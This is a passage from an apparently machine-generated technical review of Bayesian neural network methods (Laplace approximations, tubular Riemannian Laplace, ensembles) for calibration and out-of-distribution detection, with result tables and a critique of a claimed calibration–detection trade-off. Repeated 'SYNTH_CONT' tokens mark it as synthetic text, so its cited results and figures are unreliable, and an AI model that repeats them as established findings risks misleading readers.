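|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.788 | 0.804 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.842 |

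On scaled noise, the Laplace approximations usually improve detection from almost total failure to good. The exception is last-layer Laplace on MNIST, which was more confident on scaled noise (99.9% on average) than on digits (98.4%). A limit below 1 is little use for detection if it is above the confidence on familiar inputs. The good results also overstate performance somewhat, because the test noise was a scaled-up version of the noise used for tuning.

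### Adding variance that grows faster

If the logit's variance grew faster than $d^2$, its standard deviation would outgrow its mean and confidence would fall to an even split. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) achieve this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* by adding a random function with mean zero to each logit. The function is a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU units with random weights.

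In one dimension, these units switch on at evenly spaced points $c$ along the line. At position $x$, every unit with $c < x$ is active and contributes a variance proportional to $(x - c)^2$. Adding them up gives

$$\int_0^x (x - c)^2\, dc = \frac{x^3}{3}.$$

With finitely many units, the variance grows only quadratically beyond the point where the last unit switches on. The cubic variance is tiny near the origin, where the method assumes the training data lie after centring and scaling. One can therefore add the function to a trained network without refitting anything and with almost no effect on inputs similar to the training data.

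The mean logit grows like $d$ and the standard deviation like $d^{3/2}$, so their ratio shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes $K$, the probability of each class tends to $1/K$ as $d$ grows. Their proof again uses the linearised prediction and the probit formula.

The fall in confidence may start too late to help detection. Adding a variance of $0.1d^3$ to the earlier example gives a confidence of 0.78 at $d = 1$, 0.81 at $d = 10$, 0.70 at $d = 100$ and 0.58 at $d = 1{,}000$. Confidence peaks near $d = 3.7$ and falls back to its $d = 1$ value near $d = 26$. An OOD input between $d = 1$ and $d = 26$ would therefore get higher confidence than an ID input at $d = 1$. A larger multiple of $d^3$ would make confidence start falling at a smaller distance, but it would also lower confidence on familiar inputs.

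Kristiadi and colleagues found that measuring distance only in the input space had little effect near the data, so they also applied the extension to the network's hidden-layer features. An image can be far from the training data in these features even if its pixels are not. They tuned a separate variance scale for each layer on the likelihood of in-distribution validation data, either alone or with an added term that rewards equal class probabilities on smoothed noise images.

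The extension worked as intended far from the data. On noise multiplied by 2,000, it reduced the average confidence of an all-layer Laplace approximation trained on SVHN from 63.4% to 27.5%. Equal probabilities over the ten classes would give 10%, but each prediction averaged only ten samples. If each sample put all its probability on one class at random, the expected confidence would be 27.5%, so the gap from 10% probably comes from the small number of samples.

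On ordinary OOD datasets, the results were mixed. The table gives AUROCs for last-layer Laplace with and without the extension.

| Training data | OOD data | Without extension | Tuned on ID data | Tuned with noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.968 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 0.846 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.880 | 0.879 | 0.870 |
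| CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.780 |

The extension clearly helps when the training data are MNIST digits. For the colour photographs, tuning on ID data leaves the AUROCs almost unchanged. Tuning with noise images improves the detection of FashionMNIST's greyscale clothes but makes SVHN and CIFAR-100 slightly harder to detect. The FPR95 results are more favourable in some cases. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, FPR95 improves from 24.8% to 23.3% while the AUROC falls.

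On CIFAR-10, tuning with noise images also increased the reported ECE, from 0.028 without the extension to 0.125. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that calibration is "at odds with" OOD detection. They argue that this is because OOD data are often close to the training data, so a single scale per layer cannot produce high variance on the OOD data and low variance on the training data.

The reported ECE values are doubtful. On CIFAR-10, the MAP network had an accuracy of 94.3% and an average confidence of 97.0%, so its ECE could be at most 0.087 under the standard definition, but the reported value is 0.139. Average confidence is more informative. Tuning with noise images lowered it from 93.4% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, while accuracy stayed at 94.3%. The network became underconfident, but recalibration might correct much of that without affecting detection.

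When Kristiadi and colleagues tuned on more realistic outliers, replacing the noise with small ImageNet photographs, FPR95 improved on SVHN (from 9.6% to 7.3%) and CIFAR-100 (from 63.0% to 61.0%) but got much worse on CIFAR-10 (from 24.2% to 39.5%). The reported ECE rose on all three datasets. Calibration and detection therefore both got worse on CIFAR-10, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off between them.

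A network can avoid high confidence far from the training data without a distribution over its weights. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network and proves that this class comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data.

### Samples along low-loss directions

The theorems for linearised predictions do not apply to methods that run sampled weights through the real network. Each sample is then a separate ReLU network, and by the theorem of Hein and colleagues, its confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray. The averaged probability of a class therefore tends to the fraction of samples that predict that class far along the ray. If seven of ten samples predict one class there and three predict another, the confidence tends to 0.7 and the mutual information to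 0.61. If all ten predict the same class, the confidence tends to 1 and the mutual information to 0, as for a single network.

*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives a related theorem for methods that combine several ReLU classifiers, such as deep ensembles. Predictive entropy, mutual information and the variance of the class probabilities all level off far from the data, though they can still be high there if the networks disagree.

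How much the samples disagree depends on where they are drawn from. David proposes tubular Riemannian Laplace, which replaces the single Gaussian around the MAP estimate with a tube. The method starts at the MAP estimate and takes small steps in the direction of least curvature, correcting its course to keep the loss low. It then samples weights from around the resulting curve and predicts with the full non-linear network. This approach avoids the poor fit of sampled Laplace.

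Samples from the low-loss region can still agree far from the training data. In the earlier network $f(x) = w_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, samples along the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$ with positive weights fit the training data perfectly, but they all compute the same function, $\text{ReLU}(x)$. If $f(x)$ is a logit, their confidence is 0.99995 at $x = 10$ and keeps rising with $x$, while their mutual information is 0. Linearised Laplace may not be much better. If the data give a curvature of 50 in the direction that raises both weights equally and the prior precision is 1, its confidence approaches 0.9997 as $x$ grows.

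Other low-loss curves keep only the training outputs fixed, so samples along them can disagree on new inputs. Roy and colleagues sample with a random walk on surfaces made up of such curves. They prove that the samples' predictions have zero variance on the training inputs and positive variance at any test input whose output can change while the training outputs stay fixed. Their theorem doesn't show that the variance grows with distance from the training data, so a distant input could have a lower variance than a nearby one.

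David writes that his method, too, gives up any strict guarantee that predictions far from the training data will return to the prior, that is, become as uncertain as they were before training. He says the method extrapolates as the network itself does, and he leaves such guarantees as an open problem. The method may still avoid overconfidence on a particular OOD dataset, because its samples may disagree there.

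### Do far-away guarantees matter for image benchmarks?

Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot move along a ray indefinitely. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, although an optimiser can still find noise images within that range that receive high confidence. Noise multiplied by 2,000 falls outside the range, so it is a better model for inputs without natural limits, such as readings from a faulty sensor.

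In the experiments above with CIFAR-10 as the training data, last-layer Laplace improved detection of scaled noise, which lies far from the training data, from very poor to perfect. But it barely improved detection on the SVHN benchmark, where the MAP network already did well.

Real OOD images may even push the logits in the opposite direction. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on shifted data such as sketches, corrupted photographs and reviews by new users. As the test inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved closer to the best constant prediction, the one a model would make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data, which usually means low confidence.

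Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the features in the later layers. During training, each layer's weights come to respond to a limited set of directions in the previous layer's features. The features of OOD inputs lie less in those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constant bias terms dominate the output. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bias terms alone produced an output close to the best constant prediction.

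This is consistent with the theorem about rays, because rotating a digit or turning a photograph into a sketch changes its content without making its pixel values ever larger. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis also assumes inputs of bounded size. They found exceptions to their finding, including images altered to fool the network.

Smaller features can also lower the logit variance in last-layer Laplace, because the variance is a quadratic function of the features. Suppose that a familiar input has a logit with mean 3 and variance 1, and an OOD input has features in the same direction but half as large. Without a bias term, the OOD input's logit has mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. Its confidence is lower (0.81 against 0.93), so maximum softmax probability ranks the two inputs correctly, but logit variance ranks the OOD input as more familiar. The opposite happened in the example with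 growing distance, where only the variance gave the correct ranking. Real OOD features also change direction, which could raise the variance again, so experiments are needed to determine which score works better.

Distance from the training data can still matter when pixel values stay within their normal range. In the MNIST experiment with uniform noise, the MAP network had an AUROC of 0.001, against 0.846 for last-layer Laplace and 0.999 with the extension. Digits are mostly black, so noise probably produces an input of much larger magnitude than any training image. Colour photographs usually differ less from one another in brightness.

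David suggests that his method detects OOD images less well than linearised Laplace because it sacrifices behaviour far from the training data for a better fit to the posterior. The theorems give this explanation little support. His linearised baseline on CIFAR covers only the last layer, so it isn't guaranteed to return to the prior either. His OOD images, which come from SVHN, also aren't far from the training data in the theorems' sense. The difference in detection could equally come from the width of the Gaussian or from how each method's confidence ranks nearby images.

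Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, who also proved the far-away theorems, acknowledge in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) that BNNs, despite their appealing theory, tend to detect OOD inputs less well than non-Bayesian methods. They suspected that training on OOD data gave the non-Bayesian methods an advantage. When they trained BNNs on such data too, the BNNs became competitive.

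## Does the CIFAR experiment behind the claimed trade-off support it?

On CIFAR-100, David's tubular method was far better calibrated than two Laplace approximations but detected unfamiliar images less well. The experiment gives little support to his explanation that fitting the posterior better makes the method behave worse far from the training data. On CIFAR-10, the tubular method beat both Laplace approximations on both measures, and a deep ensemble did well on both measures on both datasets. The Laplace approximations also seem to have been much too uncertain about familiar images on CIFAR-100, which might be enough to explain the result there.

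### How the tubular method works

Weight settings that fit the training data well often form long, curved valleys in the loss, which a Gaussian around the MAP estimate cannot follow. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, solve a system of differential equations for each sample so that it ends up in a region of low loss. David's method traces the valley once and reuses the result for every sample:

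1. Start at the MAP estimate and find the $k$ steepest directions of the loss.
2. Find the flattest direction and take a small step along it, with a correction that pulls the weights back towards the valley floor.
3. Carry the steep directions along to the new point, adjusting them so that they stay perpendicular to the path.
4. Use the curvature in those directions to set the width of the tube at this point. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the path has $T$ steps.
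5. Draw a weight sample by choosing a random point on the path and adding a random displacement across the valley.
6. Recompute the sampled network's batch-normalisation statistics on part of the training set. These are averages that the network uses to rescale its internal values, and those of the MAP network no longer fit once the weights change.
7. Run the full non-linear network on the test input, and average the predictions over all samples.

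If $\gamma_t$ is the current point on the path and $v_t$ the flattest direction there, the second step is

$$\gamma_{t+1} = \gamma_t + \Delta s\, v_t - \eta\, (I - v_t v_t^\top)\, \nabla L(\gamma_t).$$

The matrix $I - v_t v_t^\top$ removes the part of the gradient that points along the valley, so the correction only moves the weights perpendicular to it. In the earlier network $f(x) = w_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, the flattest direction at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ raises one weight and lowers the other. A step of length 0.1 changes the product $w_1 w_2$ from 1 to 0.995. Ten such steps in a straight line would reduce it to 0.5, but correcting the weights and recomputing the direction at each point keeps the path close to the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$.

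The columns of the matrix $N_t$ are the steep directions at $\gamma_t$. A weight sample is then

$$w = \gamma_t + \beta N_t L_t z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad L_t L_t^\top = \big(N_t^\top (G_t + \delta I) N_t\big)^{-1},$$

where $G_t$ is the curvature matrix at $\gamma_t$ and $\delta$ the prior precision. With $\beta = 1$, the tube is as wide across the valley as the local curvature implies. David treats $\beta$ as a setting to tune.

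He applied the method to ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. For CIFAR-100 he used 30 steep directions, 40 steps of length 0.01 and 25 weight samples. The algorithm needs only the products of the curvature matrix with individual vectors, so it never stores the full matrix.

Some of these choices make it doubtful that the tube represents the posterior accurately. At each point the samples vary in 30 steep directions, plus one flat direction along the path. The posterior is widest in the flat directions, and the tube leaves out nearly all of them. David writes that the covariance across the valley captures the other flat directions, but his algorithm builds that covariance from the steepest directions.

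The best tube width also varied between tasks, with $\beta = 4$ on CIFAR-100, 1 on CIFAR-10, 0.05 on a toy classification problem and 0.005 on a toy regression problem. A tube that followed the local curvature would have $\beta = 1$ on every task. David chose $\beta = 4$ on CIFAR-100 because it gave the lowest validation NLL, so the good calibration there came from a tube four times as wide as the curvature implies. He did not compare the tube with HMC samples or any other direct measure of posterior fidelity.

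Some of the improvement might come from extra training. On CIFAR-100, David rescales the gradient in the correction so that its root mean square over all the weights is 1. With 11 million weights, the correction is then about $3{,}300\,\eta$ long, which is longer than the step along the valley unless $\eta$ is below 0.000003. David gives 0.1 as a typical value for the version without rescaling and presumably used a much smaller $\eta$ here, but gradient descent may still have affected the path more than the flattest direction did.

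### The results on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10

David trained one MAP network per dataset for 50 epochs and applied the Laplace approximations and the tubular method to each network. SWAG also started from the same networks. The ensemble had five members. The OOD images for CIFAR-100 came from SVHN.

| Method | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.095 | 0.803 | 0.030 | 0.909 |
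| Sampled Laplace, last layer | 0.263 | 0.845 | 0.168 | 0.904 |
| Linearised Laplace, last layer | 0.364 | 0.874 | 0.022 | 0.912 |
| SWAG | 0.092 | 0.803 | 0.023 | 0.948 |
| MC dropout | 0.089 | 0.823 | 0.041 | 0.874 |
| Tubular | 0.017 | 0.826 | 0.006 | 0.936 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.016 | 0.884 | 0.007 | 0.950 |

The claim of a trade-off rests on the CIFAR-100 results for the tubular method and the two Laplace approximations. Linearised Laplace has about twenty times the calibration error of the tubular method, but its AUROC is 0.05 higher.

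On CIFAR-10 the order reverses. The tubular method has less than a third of the calibration error of linearised Laplace and a higher AUROC. If following the posterior closely made detection worse in general, it should do so here too. The tubular method also outperforms the MAP network on both measures for both datasets, so adding this kind of uncertainty to a trained network worsened neither calibration nor detection.

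On CIFAR-10, SWAG detects OOD images slightly better than the tubular method but is less well calibrated. David attributes this to SWAG's broader covariance. Linearisation can't explain the difference, because SWAG, like the tubular method, runs its sampled weights through the full network. On CIFAR-100, SWAG is worse on both measures.

The deep ensemble is the clearest evidence that calibration and out-of-distribution detection don't have to conflict. It has the best ECE and AUROC on CIFAR-100, and its ECE on CIFAR-10 is within 0.001 of the best. Its members are ordinary non-linear networks with no guarantee of uncertainty far from the data. However, the ensemble needs five times as much training, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 is higher (78.4% against 74.5%), so it doesn't show that a single network could do as well.

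### Both Laplace baselines cover only the last layer

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of linearisation, because David applied both Laplace approximations only to the final layer, where linearisation changes nothing. The two baselines should differ only in how they turn the Gaussian over the logits into probabilities. The sampled version averages over 25 samples, while the linearised version uses the probit formula.

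On CIFAR-100, the AUROC is 0.874 with the formula, 0.845 with sampling and 0.826 for the tubular method. If the two baselines share a Gaussian, about three-fifths of the gap between linearised Laplace and the tubular method comes from the choice between the formula and sampling. The rest could come from any of the tubular method's other differences. It treats all layers as uncertain, has a different shape and width, and recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics. David did not test a MAP network with recomputed statistics, which would have shown how much that step contributes.

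David explains that linearising the full network would need too much memory and computation, because it requires the derivatives of every output with respect to a large share of the weights. However, *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) had already done this for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Its method avoids building the covariance matrix by solving an optimisation problem to draw each sample from the linearised model's posterior. One round of tuning the prior precision took 45 minutes on a single GPU. The average test log-likelihood over five seeds was −1.07, better than the MAP network's −1.40. These experiments did not test whether the method could detect SVHN images, but they show that the missing baseline was feasible.

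### Were the Laplace baselines too wide?

The ECE of linearised Laplace on CIFAR-100 is too large to come from overconfidence alone. The method's accuracy is 73.9% and confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.261 to the ECE. The reported ECE is 0.364, so underconfidence contributes at least 0.10. If all of the error were underconfidence, the network would be right 74% of the time with an average confidence of about 38%. A Gaussian that is much too wide would have this effect.

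David's method of choosing the prior precision may have made the baseline's posterior too wide. He maximised the marginal likelihood with a Kronecker-factored covariance over the last layer. Together with the probit formula, this is the default in the library that Daxberger and colleagues introduced, so it was a reasonable baseline. But he tuned the tube's width on validation NLL, which directly penalises underconfidence on familiar images, and this gave the tubular method an advantage that the baseline lacked.

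Other experiments suggest that the tuning rule matters. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* includes a Kronecker-factored approximation over all layers of ResNet-18, tuned by marginal likelihood, which overestimated uncertainty at every confidence level on CIFAR-100. A last-layer version with its prior tuned on held-out data had an NLL of 1.06, much better than the MAP network's 1.40. In David's experiment, last-layer Laplace was much worse than the MAP network, with an NLL of 1.34 for the sampled version and 1.48 for the linearised version, against 1.04. His MAP network also fitted the test data considerably better than theirs, which left less room for improvement.

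The probit formula adds to the problem. When David replaced it with 25 samples of the logits in an appendix, the ECE on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.338 to 0.236 and the NLL from 1.42 to 1.28. He concludes that the remaining error comes mainly from using a single Gaussian, but this does not follow because he kept the same prior precision. A narrower Gaussian might have removed much of the error.

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, show how well calibrated a last-layer Gaussian can be with different tuning. They chose the settings for last-layer Laplace by ECE and got an ECE of about 0.010 on CIFAR-10. They also got 0.010 on ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, but for that experiment they replaced the softmax with normalised sigmoids and changed the training loss to match.

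*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) reports the same miscalibration on CIFAR-100. Last-layer Laplace on a vision transformer had an ECE of 0.217 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.033 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 85%, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.150 of the 0.217.

*Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (2024) has the most useful comparison because it reports both calibration and OOD detection for several last-layer methods. The table gives its results for a larger network on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the OOD data. It includes the reported error ranges for AUROC.

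| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.107 | 0.799 ± 0.020 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.210 | 0.834 ± 0.014 |
| Variational last layer, fitted afterwards | 0.063 | 0.843 ± 0.001 |
| Variational last layer, trained with the network | 0.040 | 0.849 ± 0.006 |
| SNGP | 0.030 | 0.846 ± 0.019 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.041 | 0.812 ± 0.007 |

A variational last layer puts a Gaussian over the final layer's weights and fits it directly during training, rather than deriving it from the curvature of the loss. SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, uses an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer and limits how much the hidden layers can stretch or compress distances between inputs.

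Last-layer Laplace is worse calibrated than the ordinary network here but better at detection, as in David's experiment. But the variational last layer fitted afterwards, which also keeps the trained features fixed, has less than a third of the calibration error of last-layer Laplace and detects SVHN at least as well. So a last-layer Gaussian does not need to be badly calibrated to detect these images. On CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace improved both measures, cutting the ECE from 0.028 to 0.010 and raising the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.965.

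Excess width could raise the AUROC through a simple temperature effect. If every logit had the same variance $v$ for every input, the probit formula would divide all the logits by

$$T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi v}{8}},$$

which is temperature scaling. A variance of 20 corresponds to a temperature of about 3. As with ODIN, a higher temperature can improve detection. Part of the advantage of linearised Laplace might therefore be available from the MAP network with a high temperature, without any distribution over the weights. In practice the variance also differs between inputs, and this could help too.

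Some evidence goes against the idea that extra width improves detection. In Daxberger and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a more robust form of last-layer Laplace greatly lowered confidence on OOD images but barely changed the AUROC. David's sampled Laplace had an ECE of 0.168 on CIFAR-10 and a slightly lower AUROC than the MAP network. Excess width is a good explanation for the poor calibration on CIFAR-100, but only a plausible one for the better detection.

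### Random seeds, detection scores and an unexplained gap

David's result tables have no error bars, and he states that the appendix comparison of the probit formula with sampling comes from a single run. That comparison repeats some of the main measurements with somewhat different results. For example, the ECE of linearised Laplace on CIFAR-100 is 0.338 in the appendix and 0.364 in the main results.

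*Variational Bayesian Last Layers* reports several AUROC error ranges between 0.01 and 0.02 for the same pair of datasets, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The difference of 0.05 between the tubular method and linearised Laplace is probably larger than the noise, but the difference of 0.02 from sampled Laplace may not be. All the methods that David applied after training started from the same network, which removes one source of noise from the comparison but means that the order could be different for another trained network.

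The paper does not name the detection score. The score used for the MAP network cannot have measured disagreement between sampled networks, because MAP gives only one network and the AUROC would have been 0.5 instead of the reported 0.803. The score was probably maximum softmax probability or predictive entropy. If so, the experiment did not test mutual information, and the tubular method might do better or worse on that score.

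The CIFAR-10 results for sampled Laplace have another problem. In the appendix, sampled Laplace has an ECE of 0.168, while linearised Laplace with sampled logits has one of 0.022. Both methods use 25 samples, a last-layer Gaussian and a prior precision tuned by marginal likelihood. They should give nearly the same predictions, and on CIFAR-100 they do, with ECEs of 0.241 and 0.236. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* also reports similar CIFAR-10 ECEs for the sampled and linearised versions, at 0.039 and 0.033.

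Sampling error is very unlikely to produce a gap of 0.146 on a test set of 10,000 images. The two methods may have ended up with different prior precisions, or one implementation may contain an error. David does not explain the gap. Until someone does, the sampled Laplace row for CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for anything, including the claim that extra width does not improve detection.

### Evidence from small networks

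David's best evidence for his method comes from two toy problems. The networks had about 2,600 weights, so he could compute the exact Hessian and compare his method with Laplace approximations over all the weights. These baselines are not restricted to the last layer and avoid the errors of a Kronecker-factored covariance.

In the regression problem, the network learned a sine curve from 50 noisy points. David checked the uncertainty by dividing each error by the predicted standard deviation. The variance of these ratios should be close to 1, and a smaller value means the predicted uncertainty is too large.

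| Method | Root mean squared error | NLL | Variance of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Laplace | 0.87 | 3.90 | 0.002 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Tubular | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Sampled Laplace failed to recover the curve. Linearised Laplace recovered it, but its predicted standard deviations were too large by a factor of more than four, compared with nearly two for the tubular method. The tubular method also had smaller errors than linearised Laplace. The excessive standard deviations of linearised Laplace cannot explain this difference in errors, because its mean prediction is the MAP network's output regardless of the size of its standard deviations.

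The classification problem was to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. Both methods classified every point correctly, but linearised Laplace typically gave the right class a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7. The tubular method was much more confident, with an NLL of 0.09 against 0.39. David computed these scores on the full dataset, which seems to include the training points, so they don't show how well calibrated either method would be on new data.

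The toy problems support David's argument that a tube can fit the data better than a single Gaussian, even when the baseline covers the whole network. But the tuning again favours the tube. Its best width was 200 times smaller than the width implied by the curvature in the regression problem, and 20 times smaller in the classification problem. He did not try shrinking the linearised Gaussian in the same way, although doing so would have reduced its underconfidence.

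The experiments also provide little evidence about the other half of the claimed trade-off, because they include no OOD detection scores. David's maps for the half-moons show high predictive entropy over large regions for linearised Laplace, but mainly along the class boundary and far from the data for the tubular method. He regards the tubular method's sharper predictions as an advantage, since the network can extend the patterns it has learned. The same behaviour would be harmful if an unfamiliar input fell in a low-entropy region, so his explanation for CIFAR-100 is at least possible.

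### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would run the same weight samples through both the original network and its linearised version, so that both sets of predictions came from the same distribution over weights, with the same width and layers. For any sample $w$, the linearised prediction needs only the product $J(x)(w - w_{\text{MAP}})$, which standard software can compute without storing $J(x)$. Batch normalisation complicates the comparison because the original network needs new statistics for each sample, but a network with a different type of normalisation would avoid this.

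The experiment should repeat this test at several widths and plot AUROC against average confidence on familiar images. If David is right that function-space behaviour is the reason, the linearised predictions should detect OOD images better even when both versions are equally confident on familiar ones. If excess width is the reason, the two curves should nearly coincide, and AUROC should rise on both as the distribution gets wider. David already computed the validation NLL for tubes with $\beta$ equal to 2, 3 and 4 on CIFAR-100, so reporting their AUROC too would have partly answered the question.

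A test that takes less compute would use only the last-layer baseline and choose its prior precision by validation NLL, the rule David used for the tube. If the ECE then fell sharply and the AUROC dropped from 0.874 to about 0.826, the baseline's advantage in detection would have come from its excess width. If the ECE fell but the AUROC stayed near 0.874, a well-calibrated last-layer Gaussian would detect SVHN images better than the tube, and there would be no trade-off to explain. Applying a high temperature to the MAP network would show how much of the advantage comes from temperature alone.

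Either test should use at least five independently trained networks and more than one OOD dataset. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 would be a good near-OOD addition. In *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, last-layer Laplace raised the AUROC by only 0.016 on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset to detect, from 0.795 to 0.811, compared with 0.035 on SVHN.

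## Do other approximations show the same conflict?

Some other approximations show a conflict between calibration and OOD detection, but not in every experiment. Fitting a posterior around a single network usually improves both. Doing the same for every member of a large ensemble slightly improves detection but worsens the probabilities on familiar images. BNNs with low-rank weight matrices detect unfamiliar hospital records better than an ensemble but fit familiar ones less well. On film reviews, the ensemble is better at both. Recalibration might remove the causes of several of these conflicts.

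### Adding local uncertainty to a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble keeps only one point from each peak of the posterior, so fitting SWAG or a Laplace approximation around each point ought to improve it. Jordahn and colleagues tested this by replacing each of the ensemble's $K$ points with a distribution $q_k$:

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(w).$$

They used image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a small text classifier for SST-2 (film-review sentences labelled positive or negative), and a network that predicts the energy of molecules in the QM9 collection. They trained each network 30 times from different starting points. They then fitted three distributions around each trained network, using SWAG, last-layer Laplace, and last-layer Laplace refined by a normalising flow, which is a chain of invertible transformations that reshapes the Gaussian to match the posterior more closely.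 They tuned these distributions on held-out in-distribution data, separately for each network, and drew 30 random ensembles at each size of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-100. A plain ensemble with one member is just the MAP network.

| Members | NLL, plain | NLL, SWAG | NLL, last-layer Laplace | ECE, plain | ECE, SWAG | ECE, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
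| 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.997 | 0.066 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.034 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.044 | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

For a single network, both approximations improve NLL and ECE. With five members, the plain ensemble already has the lowest NLL, and its lead grows as more members are added. It has the lowest ECE from two members on. At 20 members, all three versions have an accuracy of 79.2% to 79.4%, so the differences in NLL must come mostly from their confidence.

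For the image classifiers, the OOD data were SVHN and the CIFAR dataset not used for training. In small ensembles, the added uncertainty improved both AUROC and NLL. In ensembles of 10 and 20, it improved AUROC only very slightly and worsened NLL.

Fit to the test data worsened less, or not at all, outside the image datasets. On SST-2 with 20 members, the plain ensemble and last-layer Laplace both had an NLL of 0.388. On QM9, SWAG and the flow-refined version fitted the test data slightly better than the plain ensemble.

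Some of SWAG's benefit comes from where it centres its Gaussian rather than from the spread around that centre. The centre is an average of the weights along the training path, and the network with these averaged weights is often better than the MAP estimate. For a single network on CIFAR-100, using the average alone gave about a third of SWAG's improvement in NLL (0.020 of 0.062). On QM9, ensembles of these averaged networks, with no distribution around them, detected unfamiliar molecules better than ensembles with SWAG.

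### Why calibrated members can form an underconfident ensemble

Averaging predictions can lower confidence but never raise it. For $K$ members with probabilities $p_{k,c}$ for class $c$,

$$\max_c \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,c} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_c p_{k,c}.$$

The ensemble's confidence is lower than its members' average confidence whenever the members have no top class in common. The ensemble is also usually more accurate than its members. So if the members' average confidence equals their average accuracy, the ensemble tends to be underconfident.

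Suppose that three members of an ensemble for a two-class task each have confidence 0.8 on every input, are right 80% of the time and make independent errors. All three agree on 52% of inputs, where the ensemble has confidence 0.8 and is right 98% of the time. On the rest, two members outvote the third, and the ensemble has confidence 0.6 and is right 80% of the time. Overall, the ensemble is right 90% of the time but its average confidence is only 0.70, although every member is perfectly calibrated. Real networks make correlated errors, so this underconfidence is weaker in practice.

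The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. A single network with last-layer Laplace had an accuracy of 0.735 and an ECE of 0.025, so its average confidence was at most 0.760. An ensemble of 20 such networks can't be more confident than that on average, but its accuracy was 0.792, so it must have been underconfident by at least 0.03. Averaging MAP networks corrects some of their initial overconfidence. Of all the methods, the flow-refined approximation had the lowest ECE for a single network (0.013) and the highest for 20 members (0.103).

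Tuning each member separately also counts some uncertainty twice. The variance of a logit across the whole ensemble is the average variance within members plus the variance between their means. If the best total variance for an input is 4, tuning a single network will push its variance towards 4. If every member reaches 4 and the variance between their means is 3, the ensemble has a variance of 7.

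Jordahn and colleagues tested whether the members' distributions were too wide by multiplying all the covariances by a factor $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 1. At 0.001, each distribution is practically a single point. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, shrinking the covariances improved the fit to test data in every case but one. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, some intermediate values of $\lambda$ gave a better fit than the plain ensemble, though the advantage faded as the ensembles grew. Local uncertainty can therefore help an ensemble if it is narrower than a single network would need.

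The experiment did not measure AUROC at each $\lambda$. If detection still improved at the $\lambda$ with the best NLL, there would be no conflict. Recalibrating the finished ensemble would be another test, since a temperature below 1 can correct uniform underconfidence. Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Drawing more weight samples made no difference, and when they fitted separate mixing weights for the members, the weights were nearly identical.

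### Low-rank Bayesian neural networks

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = AB^\top, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times r}.$$

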